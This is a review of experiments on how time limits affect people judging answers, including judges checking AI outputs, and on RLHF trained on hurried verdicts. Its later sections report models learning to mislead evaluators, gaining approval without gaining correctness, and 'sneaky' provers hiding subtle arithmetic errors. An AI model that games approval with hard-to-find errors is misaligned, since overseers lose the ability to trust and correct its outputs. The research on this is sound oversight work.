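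On the same documents, agreement with these experts (kappa) was 0.50 for American workers and 0.47 for Indian workers with no time limit, 0.49 and 0.50 with a 15-second limit, and 0.47 and 0.48 with a 30-second limit. The time limit on its own made little difference. The thesis reports a larger improvement in agreement with NIST's ratings, but it seems to compare single workers' untimed ratings with pooled timed ones. The pooled untimed figures, 0.34 and 0.36, are close to the 0.38 and 0.35 for a 15-second limit.

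The best results came from the final experiment, which fixed total viewing time per document at about 150 seconds and varied how many workers split that time. Workers could not move on early.

| Viewing time | Workers per document | Kappa, US | Kappa, India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 25 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 7.9 seconds | 19 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 10 seconds | 15 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 13.7 seconds | 11 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
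| 16.7 seconds | 9 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 21.5 seconds | 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 25 seconds | 6 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 37.5 seconds | 4 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 50 seconds | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Across all viewing times of 25 seconds or more, kappa averages 0.54 for American workers and 0.48 for Indian workers, only slightly above the untimed figures. Maddalena instead compares American workers' kappa of 0.61 at 30 seconds with their 0.50 without a limit. This exaggerates the benefit of a time limit because it uses the highest of ten noisy results, which differ by 0.06 or more between neighbouring viewing times.

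The apparent decline in quality after 30 seconds is also partly due to longer viewing leaving money for fewer workers, since pooling fewer opinions gives a less reliable rating. When the researchers used three workers at every viewing time, quality rose until 30 seconds and then roughly levelled off.

Any remaining benefit may come from making people look for longer. In the first experiment, which had no time limit, at least 80% of workers needed no more than 30 seconds. A compulsory 30 seconds therefore made most workers look for longer, while cutting off a slow minority who may have been distracted. This explanation fits Maddalena's finding that a compulsory viewing time worked better than a limit that let workers leave early.

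### The same person asked three times

People can guess the answers to some questions quickly but need research to be sure. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the data and code for a project at Oxford and the research organisation Ought, gives the example of whether a headline about a city council impeaching its mayor is true.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, used two sets of questions. In one, people judged without looking anything up whether a quantity was above or below a given number, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they could search the web while judging whether a political claim was true. Professional fact-checkers supplied the ground truth for these claims.

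Each person gave a fast, a medium and a slow answer to the same question. The answers were due after a total of 15, 75 and 255 seconds for estimation questions, and 30, 120 and 480 seconds for political claims. The researchers collected 18,577 answers to estimation questions from 619 people and 7,974 answers about political claims from 594 people. Most participants were volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities.

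People answered with the probability that a statement was true, and the researchers scored each answer by its squared distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. An answer of 50% always scores 0.25. An answer of 80% scores 0.04 if the statement is true and 0.64 if it is false. This score can improve when accuracy does not. For example, someone who moves from 60% to 90% on a true statement gets a better score, but both answers count as correct.

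Slow answers were significantly better than fast ones, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped. People often began at 50% and became more confident in one direction or the other as time passed. Those who were confident at the start seldom changed their minds.

Evans and colleagues think the tasks needed too little thought and research. Many questions were so easy that people were 95% to 100% sure of their answers, and others were so hard that their confidence stayed near 50%. Extra time does little to improve answers to either kind. People could also stop early, so a "slow" answer might have taken 30 seconds. The researchers recommend tasks where a little more work produces a slightly better answer, because people will not keep working if they expect no improvement.

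The project mainly aimed to reduce the human time needed for careful judgments. If a judge needs five hours to find the errors in a lecture, a developer cannot collect millions of such judgments. Evans and colleagues proposed collecting many fast judgments and a few slow ones, then training a model to predict what each person would say after thinking longer. They tested this by hiding most of the slow answers from the model. The table shows the squared error of its predictions.

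| Prediction method | Estimation questions | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best model, with 3% of slow answers | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Best model, with all slow answers in the training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |

With only 3% of the slow answers, the models kept about two-thirds of their advantage over always predicting 50%, but that advantage was small to begin with, especially for political claims. The test was also too easy in one respect, because fast and slow answers were so similar that the models had little to learn about when careful thought changes a verdict.

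These were simple statistical models from 2018, and the best ones did not use the wording of the question. Evans and colleagues expected a model with strong language and reasoning skills to do better, and current models are far better at both.

The method also reproduces the slow judge's mistakes. On estimation questions, the best model predicted people's slow answers with less error (0.098) than a predictor given the right answer and people's typical confidence in it (0.111). So other people's answers to a question predicted a person's slow answer better than the right answer did. A developer who trained on these predictions would still need accurate slow judgments.

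### Weighing sources in 10 or 30 minutes

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, studied a longer task. They asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer to settle over water it had contaminated. Participants had seven documents, including a government brochure, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder, and had to write an essay defending their decision. The researchers randomly assigned them 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot with no time limit, people took 20 minutes on average.

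They also randomly varied access to a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some participants had no chatbot, and others had it for the first third of the time, the last third or throughout. Afterwards, everyone rated each document's relevance, trustworthiness and stance on the offer. The first two columns show the share of ratings that matched the ground truth.

| Chatbot access | Source ratings, 10 minutes | Source ratings, 30 minutes | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
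|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 45.3% | 2.75 | 5.76 |
| Last third | 37.5% | 45.6% | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| First third | 33.4% | 42.7% | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 34.1% | 39.5% | 3.49 | 4.71 |

People with more time scored five to nine points higher when rating the sources, but the scores were still low. Random guessing among the three substantive options would score about a third. "I don't know" and "I didn't read this" counted as wrong, so the low scores do not mean that people with 10 minutes knew nothing. They do suggest that many participants had not examined every document, and that there was still much room for improvement even with 30 minutes.

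Judging trustworthiness matters most for catching errors. Scores on this part rose from 35% with 10 minutes to 44% with 30 minutes among people without a chatbot, and from 28% to 34% among people who had one throughout. The gap between these two groups was statistically significant with 30 minutes. Zhi and colleagues suggest that people with constant access relied on the chatbot and paid less attention to where information came from, but they advise caution because the differences were modest.

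The interaction between time and the chatbot was larger for essay scores. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on their trustworthiness, and lost points for errors such as made-up facts. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored higher. With 30 minutes, people who had started on their own tended to score higher, although the individual comparisons were not significant. The extra 20 minutes added three to four points for those who started alone and about one point for those who started with the chatbot.

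Extra time did not make the essays more balanced. Among people without a chatbot, those with 10 minutes gave 3.0 valid arguments on average, and those with 30 gave 5.1. The gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer grew almost as much, from 2.5 to 4.4, so nearly all the extra arguments supported the side that already had more. People who got the chatbot for the last 10 of their 30 minutes gave as many arguments as those who had 30 minutes without it, but their gap was smaller, at 3.4, in some cases because they added opposing points that the chatbot had mentioned.

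### When extra time was useful

Extra time seems to have helped most when judges had useful evidence left to read and could reach it before the limit. In Rahbariasl's comparison of full articles and excerpts, accuracy rose from 69% to 72% on full articles and from 72% to 73% on excerpts when the limit increased from 15 to 60 seconds. Judges used the longer limit mainly on full articles, where the time taken rose from 9 to 21 seconds, compared with 9 to 13 for excerpts. The accuracy differences are too small to prove much, but they fit the results on long passages, where selected quotations made judges both faster and more accurate. Showing judges where to look can save some search time, provided the selected evidence includes the part that matters.

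The effect of extra time also depends on how difficult the question is. Rahbariasl's judges were 85% accurate on railway accidents with either 15 or 60 seconds. On the harder topic of radio waves and brain cancer, they scored 68% with 15 seconds and 67% with 60. But on the use of dogs by police, accuracy rose from 67% to 75%. Some of this variation is probably noise, since there were so few articles per topic. Still, it matches Evans and colleagues' explanation that extra time helps with questions that a judge cannot answer at once but can make progress on.

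Judges also need a reason to use the time. Those who could finish before the limit usually did, whether they had 90 seconds for a story or 60 seconds for a news article. By contrast, the untimed readers in QuALITY earned $6.50 for the task plus 50 cents for each answer that matched the consensus, and they lost access to the work if their accuracy fell below 75%. Their high scores therefore reflect strong incentives and careful selection as well as unlimited time. A developer who removed the time limit but paid a flat fee per verdict might see much less improvement.

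## Checking an AI's answer or advice after seeing it

People who review AI outputs usually see the AI's answer before they start checking it, and can then use extra time to look for mistakes or for reasons to agree. Recchia and colleagues tracked judges as they checked answers to questions that take some minutes to research. Other experiments varied how long people had to accept or reject an AI's advice, usually by seconds.

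### Twenty minutes of online research

The 106 freelancers in the main experiment each judged 48 answers from the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The questions each had two options and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 was right on nine of the 12 questions in each subject. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed by one word, so a judge could probably choose between them with a dictionary. The legal and medical questions were harder to look up, because the researchers had reworded them until a web search no longer found the originals.

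Judges knew the AI was usually but not always right. They gave their probabilities at the three stages described earlier, and a random half of them also received six AI-written suggestions of things to look up.

Final accuracy was 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, compared with 75% for simply deferring. For the earlier stages, Recchia and colleagues report log odds instead of the percentage of correct verdicts. The log odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50%, 1.1 at 75% and 2.2 at 90%. Converting the averages back into probabilities shows roughly how confident a typical judge was in the right answer.

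| Stage | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer | 53% | 54% |
| After reading it | 63% | 64% |
| After 20 minutes of research | 79% | 76% |

More than half of the rise in log odds came during the research, but judges could have produced much of that gain without learning which answers were wrong. The AI was right three times out of four, so someone who grew surer of it on every question would, on average, grow surer of the right answer. The rise also doesn't show that people changed their verdicts. If most judges already sided with the AI after reading its answer, they were about as accurate before the research as they would ever be.

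The published figures allow a rough estimate of how far judges moved towards right and wrong AI answers. Let $r$ and $w$ be the average increase in the log odds of the AI's answer, from the first reading to the last, when that answer was right and when it was wrong. For judges without suggestions, Recchia and colleagues found a difference of 0.72 between the two, and an average increase of 1.17 for the correct answer:

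$$r - w = 0.72, \qquad 0.75r - 0.25w = 1.17$$

The second equation has a minus sign because moving towards a wrong answer means moving away from the correct one. The solution is $r \approx 2.0$ and $w \approx 1.3$. A judge who began at 50% would therefore end up 88% sure of the AI's answer when it was right and 78% sure when it was wrong. Judges could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they usually ended up favouring the AI's answer in both cases.

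Part of that movement towards wrong answers happened while judges were doing their research. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs. Judges' written explanations suggest that many became more confident in the AI's answer when their searches found nothing that contradicted it. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

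### What 16 hours of research bought

At 20 minutes per question, each judge did about 16 hours of research. The basic pay was $840, or $52.50 per hour of research, though this pay also covered reading the questions and filling in forms. Together, the 106 judges did roughly 1,700 hours of research and earned about $89,000 in basic pay.

An overall accuracy of 74% limits how many errors the judges can have caught. A judge who accepted 90% of the right answers must have rejected about 26% of the wrong ones. In 16 hours, that judge would have caught three of the AI's 12 errors and wrongly rejected about four of its 36 right answers. A judge who accepted 95% of the right answers would have caught only one error, and one who accepted 85% would have caught five.

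Paying for accuracy made little difference. The researchers offered the last 39 judges $15 for each correct answer. Among those without suggestions, accuracy was 74%, the same as in the earlier group. Among those with suggestions, it was 75%, compared with 72% in the earlier group, but the researchers had also changed the instructions, and the groups were small.

Another ten people researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more than the judges' scores. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 judges who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. This is weak evidence, because the group had only ten people and assignment was not random. But seeing the AI's answer seems to have helped people who were poor at research and held back those who were good at it, bringing everyone's score closer to 75%.

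The experiment cannot show how accuracy varies across time limits, because every judge had the same target of 20 minutes. No group gave a final verdict straight after reading the AI's answer. The second reading is only a partial substitute, because judges knew they could revise it. Most of the judges were not experts, and GPT-4 is far behind current models, which make fewer mistakes on questions like these. Their remaining mistakes may be harder to find.

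The judges' screen recordings may contain the missing part of the curve. Recchia and colleagues asked judges to film each research session and to adjust their probabilities whenever they learned something important. With 106 judges and 48 questions, there would be about 5,000 recordings, which could show how accuracy changed minute by minute. The researchers also had recordings from the ten people who never saw the AI's answers. They trained GPT-4o on text versions of 72 research sessions by the top two scorers in that group, but it did no better than the original model did when simply asked the questions.

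### Accepting or rejecting advice in 10 to 25 seconds

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, varied the time participants were allowed. They asked 47 people on Mechanical Turk to predict whether school students would pass or fail a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, and a simple statistical model's prediction. They first practised on 15 students and learned that the model was 85% accurate, which was true of the practice cases but not of the cases that followed.

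Each person then judged 36 students, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. The four time limits came in random order, and nobody could move on early. For eight students, the researchers had secretly reversed a correct prediction. They chose cases of medium difficulty that a trained person had a fair chance of getting right.

People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected about 10% of the other predictions however long they had, so the extra time did not simply make them more suspicious. The fitted trend is an increase of about one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points, so the extra 15 seconds could have raised the rejection rate for reversed predictions by anywhere from two to 27 points.

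The model also made its own mistakes. The predictions people saw were 58% accurate, so seven of the 28 unaltered ones were wrong. Since people rejected only about three of those 28, they must have accepted most of the seven errors, even with 25 seconds. The errors probably involved students whose records pointed to the wrong result, such as someone with good habits who failed. Extra time helped people reject predictions that clashed with what they had learned, but it could not help when the facts on the screen supported the error.

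Rastogi and colleagues attribute the effect of time to anchoring. A person who has seen a possible answer starts from it and adjusts until they reach something plausible, and they often stop too soon. The researchers describe this with a formula for the odds a judge gives to one outcome over the other:

$$\text{odds} = E^{\alpha} \times M^{\beta} \times P^{\gamma}$$

Here $E$ is how strongly the facts favour the outcome, $M$ is how strongly the AI's prediction favours it, and $P$ is the odds the judge would have given before seeing either. For a rational judge, all three exponents are 1. A judge who anchors on the AI has $\beta$ greater than 1, and a judge with confirmation bias has $\gamma$ greater than 1.

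Suppose a judge has no initial opinion and the AI is right three times out of four, so $M = 3$ for the AI's answer. A rational judge should reject that answer if the evidence favours the alternative by more than three to one. A judge with $\beta = 2$ rejects it only if the evidence favours the alternative by more than nine to one. More time can lower $\beta$, or it can help the judge find stronger evidence. In the student task, all the evidence was on the screen, so time could help only by letting people read and weigh it properly. Recchia's judges had to find the evidence first.

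### Giving more time where the AI is less sure

If extra time mainly helps when the AI is wrong, a reviewer with a fixed amount of time should spend it on the wrong answers. Reviewers don't know in advance which answers are wrong, so Rastogi and colleagues used the AI's confidence as a guide. They assumed that more time raises accuracy on low-confidence predictions and lowers it on high-confidence ones. Under that assumption, they proved that the best plan is to spend as little time as possible on high-confidence predictions and the rest on low-confidence ones. Shifting some time towards low-confidence predictions still helps even if extra time raises accuracy on both kinds, as long as it raises it more on the low-confidence ones.

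In a test of the plan, 479 new participants each judged 40 students. The model was now given only seven of the ten facts, so people had some information that it lacked. Half of its predictions counted as unsure. Everyone who saw the predictions had the same average time, 17.5 seconds.

| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
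| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time by AI confidence | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time by AI confidence, with a label | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Shifting time to the predictions the AI was unsure about had almost no effect by itself. When people also saw a label showing whether the AI's confidence was low or high, their accuracy rose by about six points on predictions where the AI was unsure and wrong. The label alone may explain that gain, because no group saw it with equal time for every student. None of the plans significantly changed overall accuracy.

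People without the AI, given 25 seconds, were right on 62% of the students about whom the AI was unsure and wrong. People who saw the AI's prediction and had the same amount of time were right on 37.5%. Seeing a wrong answer therefore lowered accuracy even though 25 seconds was long enough to judge these students without the AI.

The model's confidence was also a poor guide to its mistakes. Its confident predictions were right only 70% of the time, which implies that six of its 16 errors were among the predictions that participants had just 10 seconds each to judge. Any plan that allots time by confidence gives confident errors the least scrutiny. Participants also agreed with the confident predictions slightly less often (84%, against 88% with equal time) when only unsure predictions got longer times and nobody explained why. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants had come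 to distrust the model.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a plan that adds pauses based on the judge's trust in the AI instead of the AI's confidence. When trust is high, the judge sees the advice and has to wait 10 seconds before making a final decision. When trust is low, the judge waits 10 seconds for the advice and sees a message that the AI is thinking, although it is doing no extra work. The first pause is meant to prevent deference, and the second to keep people from dismissing good advice. This plan could give judges more time on errors the AI makes confidently, which a plan based on the AI's confidence would miss, but only if the system can detect how much a judge trusts it.

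### Hurrying people before and after the advice

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A second-best choice earned half marks. To create time pressure, the researchers showed one clock counting down the session and another for the recommended 60 seconds per alien, which people could exceed.

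The first experiment had 159 participants, who worked with and without the clocks in alternating five-minute sessions. Each cell in this table gives the result without the clocks, then with them.

| When the AI's advice appeared | Time taken | Score | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 63 s, 41 s | 58%, 59% | |
| With the puzzle | 48 s, 39 s | 74%, 72% | 51%, 56% |
| After a first answer | 65 s, 56 s | 75%, 75% | 37%, 42% |

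People worked faster with the clocks on, but their scores barely changed. They followed slightly more of the flawed advice, though for advice shown with the puzzle the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The design may have hidden part of the effect, because people who had worked under time pressure kept hurrying in later sessions without clocks.

Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people each worked for one 20-minute session, either with or without the clocks. This time, among people who saw the advice with the puzzle, time pressure significantly increased the share of flawed advice they followed (p = 0.008). Under pressure, they also followed more of the flawed advice than people who had to answer before seeing it, but their scores were not significantly lower and they were faster.

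A rise in over-reliance can easily leave the overall score unchanged. Flawed advice made up 40% of the advice, so following it five percentage points more often changes the answer to two puzzles in 100. Some of those changes lose only half a mark, and faster acceptance of good advice can make up for the rest. If a wrong answer does much more harm than a right answer does good, as with a dangerous drug, the average score does not reflect that harm.

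People who followed a lot of flawed advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too, and they also answered faster. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues found signs that these people became more accurate when they had to answer before seeing the advice. A developer might improve accuracy more by slowing down this group than by giving everyone more time.

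*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2024) found a similar shift in specialist work, using a pathology task in which people made estimates with help from an AI. Average reliance on the AI, scored from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its estimate), rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it. Confidence hardly changed, going from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. The reliance score doesn't distinguish good advice from bad, so a higher score could mean better or worse estimates.

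One experiment seems to contradict this pattern. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how long people had to look at a problem first and how long they had to make their final decision. More time for the final decision made people more likely to follow the AI. The effect of the time for the first look depended on the task.

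The two results are consistent if people anchor on whichever answer comes first. Rastogi's participants saw the AI's prediction from the start, and extra time helped them move away from it. Cao's participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and they generally kept their own. Extra time may have helped them switch to the AI's. If so, more time reduces the influence of the first answer, which improves accuracy only when the second answer or the evidence is better.

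*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found that people who took longer after seeing the advice moved further towards it. However, the experiment did not control how long people took, and the paper cautions against treating the link as causal, because deciding to revise an answer and moving the slider to do so takes time.

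### Delaying the advice

A designer can also add time before the advice appears. Rastogi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Park and colleagues made people deliberate for longer before they saw the AI's prediction. The paper's title, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, gives the main result. People who have already worked on a problem have something to compare the prediction with. Assessing an algorithm better should help them decide when to overrule it, but does not necessarily lead to better final decisions.

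Waiting for an answer can also change how good it seems without changing how well people check it. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) compared delays of 2, 9 and 20 seconds before a chatbot replied. People rated the replies highest after about nine seconds. After 20 seconds, some lost patience or wondered whether their internet connection had failed.

Earlier findings on such delays conflict. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) cites research in which people judged an algorithm's slow predictions to be less accurate, because they expect prediction to be easy for a machine. People now use models that visibly take time to reason, so they may interpret a pause differently. Either way, a developer who compares two models through human ratings should make both reply at the same speed, or the difference in waiting time will affect the ratings.

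### Looking for support or lacking knowledge

Twenty minutes of research may have helped so little in Recchia's experiment because judges looked for support for the answer they had just read, or because they lacked the knowledge to find and use the evidence against it. Hiding the AI's answer at first could fix the first problem, while the second calls for experts or much more time.

The judges' own explanations support the first reason, and so does a shorter experiment by Recchia and colleagues. In that experiment, 192 people each answered four similar questions after questioning GPT-3.5, without web access, for a median of seven minutes per question. They were 71% accurate, below the AI's 75%. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had originally got wrong, or 38%, which implies about 82% on those it had got right. The 38% overstates how well they caught errors themselves,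 because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot switched to the right answer and argued for it.

Half of these people first read an AI-written argument for each option. They then moved less far towards the AI's original answer than the other half did, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. The arguments may have made them take the other option seriously. But the arguments also contained information, which could have helped people who simply didn't know enough.

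Other evidence points to a lack of knowledge. Experts reviewed the AI-written research suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong in the main experiment. They thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and many would have taken a long time to follow up. The ten people who never saw the AI's answers had no AI answer to confirm, yet their average score was no higher than the others'. But two of them did very well, so at least some people could find the necessary evidence online.

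The average for those ten people mixes easy and hard questions, so their accuracy on the 12 questions the AI got wrong would be more useful. If it was close to their overall 73%, non-experts could have found these errors, and the AI's answers led the other judges to miss them. If it was as low as the other judges' accuracy, the questions were too hard for non-experts. Ten people and 12 questions give 120 verdicts, enough to detect a large difference, and Recchia and colleagues have published their data.

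A new experiment could distinguish between the two explanations more reliably by changing one condition at a time and counting how many wrong AI answers judges reject.

| Change | If judges look for support | If judges lack knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the AI's answer until the research is done | They reject many more wrong answers | Little changes |
| Ask judges to make the case for the other option first | They reject more wrong answers | Little changes |
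| Use experts, who see the AI's answer first | Experts also accept many wrong answers | Experts reject most wrong answers |
| Allow an hour instead of 20 minutes | Confidence in wrong answers keeps rising | Confidence in wrong answers falls if judges have time to learn the subject |

Rastogi's results suggest that both explanations could be true of the same judge. Seeing a wrong prediction lowered people's accuracy even on students they could judge unaided, and extra time did little to help them catch errors that the facts seemed to support. Screen recordings could show which problem came first on a given question. A judge who never searched for the other option was probably looking for support for the answer they had seen. If a judge opened the page with the decisive rule and still chose the wrong answer, they probably didn't know how to apply it.

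## When models are trained on the verdicts of hurried judges

A time–accuracy curve measured on one model may not hold for its successor, because developers often use judges' verdicts to train the successor. Training rewards whatever judges approve, including wrong answers whose errors take longer to find than the time limit allows.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Thirty of its wrong answers contain errors that a judge can find in one minute, and the other ten contain errors that take ten minutes to find. Judges have three minutes per answer and approve every answer in which they find no error. They approve 70 answers, ten of which are wrong.

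Training then pushes the model away from the 30 answers that judges rejected. The model can gain approval on those questions either by answering correctly or by making errors that take longer to find. Suppose it now answers ten of them correctly, makes errors that take ten minutes to find in 15, and still makes errors that take one minute to find in the other five. Judges now approve 95 answers, of which 70 are right.

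| Time allowed | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 60% | 70% |
| 3 minutes | 90% | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 100% | 100% |

The model has improved by ten points, but judges' approval of it has risen by 25. Extending the time limit from three minutes to ten would have raised judges' accuracy by ten points on the old model, and raises it by 25 on the new one. A developer who relied on the curve measured on the old model would underestimate the benefit of longer reviews.

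Judges can miss a larger share of errors even when training works well. If the model had learned to answer all 30 rejected questions correctly, accuracy at three minutes would still be 90%, but judges would accept every error that remained.

Judges working under a time limit can miss even simple errors. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated language models' answers sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and missed errors as a result.

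### False acceptance before and after training

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two small, older models. One answered questions about QuALITY passages, and the other wrote short programs. Thirty-five people judged the answers and ten students judged the programs, without knowing whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model that imitated verdicts on similar arguments and once with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

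| Task and source of reward | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 57.1% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 59.2% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 68.7% | 54.3% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Judges approved the models' outputs more often after training, with increases of 6, 9 and 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more likely to be correct. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape models, reproduces figures showing that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the version trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

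The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase means that the wrong answers had become more convincing. If training had only removed the easy errors, judges would have accepted wrong answers to these questions as often as before.

Judges were at least as careful after the model was trained as before. They still used the full three minutes on questions, and their average time on programs rose from 540 to 558 seconds out of the 600 allowed. They also wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

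More tests of the same sort might not have helped much. One faulty program from the trained model passed all four tests a judge wrote for it, but only 27% of the tests in the benchmark. It would have passed four tests drawn at random from the benchmark only about 0.5% of the time ($0.27^4$), so the judge's tests were evidently much easier. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex logic, so judges had to rely more on tests.

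The researchers designed the programming reward to imitate hurried judges. Judges in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward went to any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. The question-answering model is less closely tied to time limits. One of its rewards came from people's verdicts on arguments, but those people had no time limit, and nobody trained a model on the three-minute verdicts.

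In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being right instead. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the damage.

### A dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the training code may explain much of the result. The reward models for question answering were not given the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model being trained was given only the opening of each passage, which in about 88% of cases lacked enough information to answer the question. It could therefore still learn to be persuasive, with little chance of learning to answer correctly.

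Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment based on Chatbot Arena votes with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1 8B) and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the programming experiment, in which they found milder flaws, such as cutting off about a third of the problem descriptions.

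Wen and colleagues replied that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. But their human judges had the passage and three minutes to search it. A reward model that never sees the passage is like a judge with no time to read it, and training with it probably encourages bluffing more than training on three-minute verdicts would.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human judges, so their results do not contradict the finding that people with the same time limit were much worse at judging the trained models' outputs. How often ordinary training produces models like these remains in doubt.

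### Training models to be easy to check

Training can also make outputs easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 75 people 45 seconds to decide, without a calculator or scratch paper, whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. The judges saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model, all from the GPT-4 family, so their accuracy did not depend on how often the model was right.

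The researchers first trained a model only to reach the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. Judges slowed down, and according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors as they did on the less heavily trained model's solutions. Length could explain part of this, since an average reader gets through about 180 words in 45 seconds.

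The alternative was to train the model against a much smaller one, called the verifier, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The larger model receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. When helpful, it earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. When sneaky, it earns reward for wrong solutions that do.
3. The new solutions, including the successful tricks, go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

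Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the model solved many more problems than it had at the start, and people judged its helpful solutions about as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. OpenAI reports that this method kept about half the problem-solving improvement from training for correctness alone.

The sneaky solutions became harder to catch. An early wrong solution that fooled the verifier discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" to try to work out how many glasses were left. A later one, about sharing the cost of some paint, was sound except that it divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raised the amount of paint from three gallons to four and each person's share from $75 to $100. A judge can reject the lemonade solution after reading a few sentences but has to redo the arithmetic to reject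 the paint solution.

People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round, but this result comes from a weak pilot with only ten judges, who worked under a one-minute limit. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their scores, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge.

The same pilot included a model that earned reward for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was right, a setup closer to ordinary RLHF. Judges' accuracy on its solutions did not change significantly over three rounds, but with so few judges, the pilot could easily have missed a moderate decline.

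Training can therefore lower or raise the accuracy that judges reach in a fixed time, depending on what it rewards. In Wen's programming experiment, the same two simple tests determined the reward throughout training, so a trick that worked once kept working. Kirchner's helpful model had to be both correct and convincing to earn its reward, and the verifier kept learning from the tricks that had fooled it. Kirchner's method needs known correct answers during training, which developers often lack for the outputs that most need human judgment.

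### Evidence from newer models

Since then, researchers have found similar patterns in other models, though often with AI models doing the grading. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), two AI graders agreed with each other less after reinforcement learning made a model's image captions more accurate. The paper's explanation is that the model had made more obvious errors before the training, which both graders could spot, while the errors that remained were often subtler.

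*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) adds that rewarding a model only for right answers does not guarantee reasoning that another AI model can follow to the same answer. Other work points to a conflict between approval and truth. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but misleading language also became more common. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that techniques that make models more persuasive also make them less factually accurate.

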